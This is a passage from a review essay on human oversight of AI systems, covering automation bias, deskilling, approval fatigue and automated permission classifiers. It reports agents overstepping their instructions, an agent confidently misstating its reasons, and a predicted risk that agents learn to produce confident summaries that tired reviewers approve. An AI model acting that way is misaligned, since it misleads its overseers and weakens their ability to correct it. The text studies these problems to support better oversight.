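Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. Seeing the results of their first three solutions between rounds may have helped, and so may practice. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed after they saw their earlier results, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

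In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. In 23 cases these extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases people tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Five people looked at that evidence and didn't see what it meant, and four more recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The improvement in the second round came from better checks, since people were no more likely to check than before.

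Unlike Skitka's students, the programmers did check, but they often looked in the wrong place. A reminder to verify the output would have done little to help someone who believed she already was.

It also complicates Sellen and Horvitz's suggestion of looking for automation bias in telemetry. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, and they spent more of the longer time not typing. Measuring engagement by keystrokes would therefore have underrated the people who were reading carefully. Eye movements and heart rate weren't reliable indicators either.

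Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what happened after the agent had visibly failed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this holds up, a single success was enough to restore misplaced trust, whereas complacency took about twenty minutes to appear in Parasuraman's experiment. But only six people were in the group with the intervening task, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The defects also varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent's timetable code merged back-to-back classes. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, though with so few people the adjustment can't remove all doubt.

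No one in the experiment reviewed code written by a human programmer, so participants might have missed the same defects in a colleague's work. They fixed 39 per cent of the defects overall, but that figure depends on which defects the researchers chose to plant and does not estimate how often programmers catch real ones.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although those groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

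### Explaining how the assistant works

Explaining how AI works might help people catch its mistakes, even if familiarity with it doesn't. Sellen and Horvitz recommend making systems intelligible, and Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues tested one version of this advice in *From Use to Oversight* (2026). They studied mental models, meaning people's understanding of what a system does and how it works. Forty-eight people with little experience of AI writing assistants each wrote a job cover letter using an assistant that suggested how to continue a sentence. Half had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half had watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the language model produced its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

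People who knew how the assistant worked wrote letters with more errors, although Rismani and colleagues had expected them to catch more mistakes. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and found the assistant somewhat easier to use. The researchers think the explanation of how the assistant worked may have made it seem more competent, leading people to rely on it too much.

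It would be a mistake to conclude much from this about the harm of explanations.

 

The finding is fragile. Flawed suggestions made up a larger share of what the better-informed group accepted, but the difference was not significant, and it went the other way in a pilot with eight people. The better-informed group also had fewer native English speakers (10 of 24, against 16 of 24), though the researchers found no sign that this explained the result. The groups did not differ significantly on most other measures, including how much people edited the suggestions and the overall quality of the letters.

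The experiment also provides little evidence about mode confusion. Knowing how the automatic throttle worked would have helped the Asiana pilot, but readers can spot a misspelt word without understanding how the assistant works. Marking doubtful words might help them, and Rismani and colleagues recommend that designers put more effort into features like this than into longer explanations. Sellen and Horvitz's advice also covers such features, but the experiment did not test them.

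### Learning with an assistant

The programmers who caught the agent's defects tended to know more about programming, so it matters how people acquire that knowledge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether an AI assistant hinders that learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

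The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. People with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

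Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
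| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The last three groups learned about as much as people without AI, or more. This fits Sellen and Horvitz's advice to design the assistant as a coach. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own way of working. A programmer curious enough to ask why the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway. Researchers would have to assign people to coaching at random to find out whether it causes the learning.

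Similar evidence comes from outside programming. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a common pattern in controlled studies, where AI improves immediate performance but leaves unaided performance flat or lower, and the results depend heavily on how people interact with it. It cautions that this does not establish that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

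These experiments concern people who fail to acquire a skill, whereas the pilots in Casner's study may have lost one they already had. Shen and Tamkin quizzed the programmers minutes after the task, so the results can't show what they would remember a month later, or whether those who used AI would catch up.

In the first of their early trials, 35 per cent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after the researchers warned them more explicitly. This suggests that a law firm that asks its trainees to write one memo a week without AI may have trouble making them do it.

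### AI alone, people alone and both together

Horvitz also co-authored Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

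Skitka's students had matched their aid, but these doctors scored well below theirs, so they must have rejected or failed to obtain much of the correct advice. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. It mentions one likely reason, algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. People can evidently trust AI too much in one setting and too little in another, and putting a human in charge does not by itself correct either mistake.

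The comparison gave GPT-4 an advantage because the researchers wrote its prompts and the written cases already contained the patient's history and test results, which a doctor normally has to gather. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models are much more capable.

These results don't refute the accountability argument for human command, but they do mean that accountability can cost some patients a correct diagnosis.

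A large Swedish trial of breast screening shows that people and AI can also do better than people alone. The AI, which was not generative, gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every scan without AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity*, reported the results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

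The AI in the Swedish trial offered an opinion that a doctor could accept or reject, and it also determined which scans got a second reader. The radiologists therefore gave more of their attention to scans that were more likely to show cancer. That may be part of why the combination worked, but the trial did not test it separately. The trial also had no group of women whose scans were read by AI alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added.

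## Oversight and skill in everyday work with AI

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists did with AI, while Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who are used to AI do without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics then switched it on or off depending on the date.

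In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 procedures they did without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so trainees failing to learn does not explain the drop.

The study was observational, and no clinics went without the software for comparison, so we can't tell how detection would have changed anyway. During the study, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination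 took. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups were already doing worse than usual. But the figures would be the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

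Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. A doctor who expects the software to point out growths might look less carefully when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less focused and less motivated. That would be closer to complacency than de-skilling, and the remedy might be a change of habit instead of retraining.

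Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

### Supervising coding agents

Unlike the colonoscopy software, which advises a doctor who still does the work, a coding agent does the work while a person supervises. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used such agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

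The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and instead put their effort in before and after. They wrote standing instructions, listed files the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it, and split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the small pieces made live monitoring seem unnecessary. The developers' approach looks more like the engagement that Sellen and Horvitz recommend than the long, dull monitoring they feared.

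Taking over from an agent was still hard. One developer found that correcting an agent once it had gone off course did not work, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Another wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code first. The stakes were lower than in a cockpit, but the developer faced the same problem as a pilot who has not been following the autopilot.

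The developers took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, skimmed its summaries, and accepted code that passed its tests. The silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment also passed the supplied checks. Some developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

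Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect the developer to explain how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes, which is reasonable if nobody will depend on the result. The interviews can't show how many errors got through, since they record only what people said they did. They also took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on longer jobs. In early 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reported that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

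### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and a long job can produce dozens of requests. With so many requests, people can stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of requests that users approve at 93 per cent in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97 per cent in August 2026.

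A high approval rate alone does not prove careless review. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, someone who reads each one closely will also approve 97. To judge the reviewers, we need to know how many of the dangerous requests they refuse. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may have rejected those plans only because they wanted something different.

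Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier, a second AI system that checks each command before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

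The testers' own projects weren't at risk, so the experiment probably understates how often developers would protect their files. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during the session, because the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end.

Some users had already stopped approving each step. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with stepping in when something looked wrong, which may be a better use of their attention.

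In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but it also published the classifier's failures. In March the classifier had missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

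Under this arrangement, the person sets the goal and one machine allows or blocks another's actions. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may not have been following the work, and the remaining decisions are likely to be difficult. Bainbridge described the same division of labour in control rooms.

### When the co-pilot becomes an autopilot

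Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, are more concerned about AI output with no obvious mistake than about plain errors, such as a dangerous command that a tester approves. The paper starts from Sellen and Horvitz's co-pilot metaphor. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft.

They point out that a summary can be accurate and still leave out what matters to its reader. There is no correct summary to check it against, and people tend to accept the first version that seems good enough. As AI becomes more accurate, people can safely delegate more and have less reason to think about the result. They stay formally in charge but pay little attention to the work. The evidence for this is indirect. Sarkar and colleagues cite studies in which people using AI produced more similar work, but someone who accepts a routine email unchanged may have correctly judged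 that it is good enough.

Sarkar and colleagues' remedy is an AI that criticises as well as assists. They built a prototype that helps people choose a shortlist from a spreadsheet, such as job applicants or films. It suggests up to five criteria and ranks the rows. Beside each criterion it shows a "provocation", a short note on the criterion's biases, limits or alternatives. The user can rewrite the criterion, change its weight or ignore the note. Sarkar and colleagues also consider having the AI criticise the user's own writing and requests. If the contract lawyer asked for the strongest grounds for termination, the AI might prompt her to check whether her client could find another supplier in time.

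When they published, they had not tested whether the provocations made anyone think harder. They cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which people judged the logic of divisive statements better when an AI asked them a question than when it gave them an explanation. The method still depends on people reading the notes, and those who skim an agent's summaries may skim its criticism too.

### Calibrated confidence

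Sarkar and colleagues set factual errors aside because they expected developers to fix them. They called hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, "gaps we know how to plug". Until developers fix them, people need to know which statements to doubt, and Sellen and Horvitz want them to have confidence estimates for this purpose.

One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed got no such warning. The developer estimated that 10 per cent of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something but still sounded very confident.

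Calibration alone would not solve this. If the agent were right 90 per cent of the time and reported 90 per cent confidence in every explanation, it would be well calibrated, but the developer still couldn't tell which explanations were wrong. A lawyer would have the same problem with citations. She needs the assistant to report lower confidence in the citations that are more likely to be wrong.

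Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which an AI's statements of uncertainty reduced people's over-reliance on its answers.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than Sarkar and colleagues, arguing that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Passi also co-wrote the study of developers.

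An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so its supervisor makes quick judgements and approves too easily. She also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge she needs to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues fear that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve, which would weaken the next review.

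The argument combines fatigue and loss of skill, but a break can relieve only the fatigue. Anthropic's testers provide fairly direct evidence of fatigue. The feedback loop is a prediction, and the case for lasting damage is weaker than the case for fatigue because much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to write or make decisions, not people who supervise agents for months.

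Their main remedies divide the work between the companies that build agents and the employers that use them:

- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Agents ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and present related changes together.
- Employers plant known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses them gets a break, a different task or retraining.
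- Staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, and take turns at supervision.
- The person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval, and employers drop output targets that discourage careful checking.

Planted errors would show how many bad results a reviewer catches, which an approval rate does not. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against staff. Having reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's advice has less support than they imply, since it did not help the radiologists in Fogliato's study tell good advice from bad.

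Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise during a long plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The reply is strongest for agents that act without pausing, but developers who split a job into small, testable pieces have already adapted to some extent.

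Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records of an agent's actions will solve the problem. But they answer that a tired reviewer won't read the explanations closely, and that changing the interface can't reduce her working hours.

They also address the view that oversight will become unnecessary once developers train AI to follow human values reliably. They answer that nobody has shown this can be done, and that training on human ratings can't guarantee it if the raters prefer fluent, agreeable answers and have stopped checking them. This argument would not rule out other training methods or automated checking, and Anthropic's classifier outperformed the human testers on the commands in its experiment.

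### A better checker and a weaker fallback

A good automated checker can create a problem. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation whose staff look for errors with help from a checker that sometimes stops working. Practice keeps staff skilled but slows production. The organisation knows that skills fade, pays the full cost of every missed error, and chooses the amount of practice that minimises its total costs.

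In the model, detection depends on how clearly the available evidence separates faulty work from sound work. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, calls this separation d′. The evidence adds up as follows:

d′² = 0.25 + staff skill + checker's contribution

The 0.25 is what people without special training can detect. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work, its chance of catching an error is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A weak checker contributes 2.25 and a strong one 16.

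| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Staff skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

While the strong checker is running, skill adds almost nothing to detection. In the formula, raising skill to 5.12 increases detection from 99.3 to about 99.9 per cent with the strong checker, which hardly justifies the effort of practising, and from about 53 to 86.8 per cent with the weak one. The organisation with the strong checker therefore stops practising, and when the checker fails, its staff catch little more than untrained people would. They begin to retrain at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

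Gan and Gan chose the numbers in these calculations for illustration, not from measured failure rates, and a "period" has no fixed length. The result also depends on the assumption that a better checker makes extra human skill less valuable. If a better checker instead gave experts more to work with, the organisation might have reason to keep them in practice. The model leaves out automation bias.

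Within the model, giving up practice is not a mistake. Over a long history that includes the checker's failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. But its misses are concentrated in periods when the checker is down. An organisation that can't accept this could require that staff always be able to catch at least half of all errors, which adds about 15 per cent to its costs with the strong checker. It could also accept false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work during a failure, rather than 5 per cent, which raises initial detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without any extra skill.

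A promise to retrain staff after a failure is not enough, because training takes time. If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need to start with about 37 per cent more skill than the minimum.

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the rules for nuclear reactor operators in the United States, who must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year. Organisations that rely on automated checkers could set a minimum amount of unaided checking and test their staff on work with planted errors. A law firm could give its lawyers a mix of sound and faulty contracts and draft memos to check without the assistant, then record the errors they missed and the sound passages they wrongly marked as faulty.
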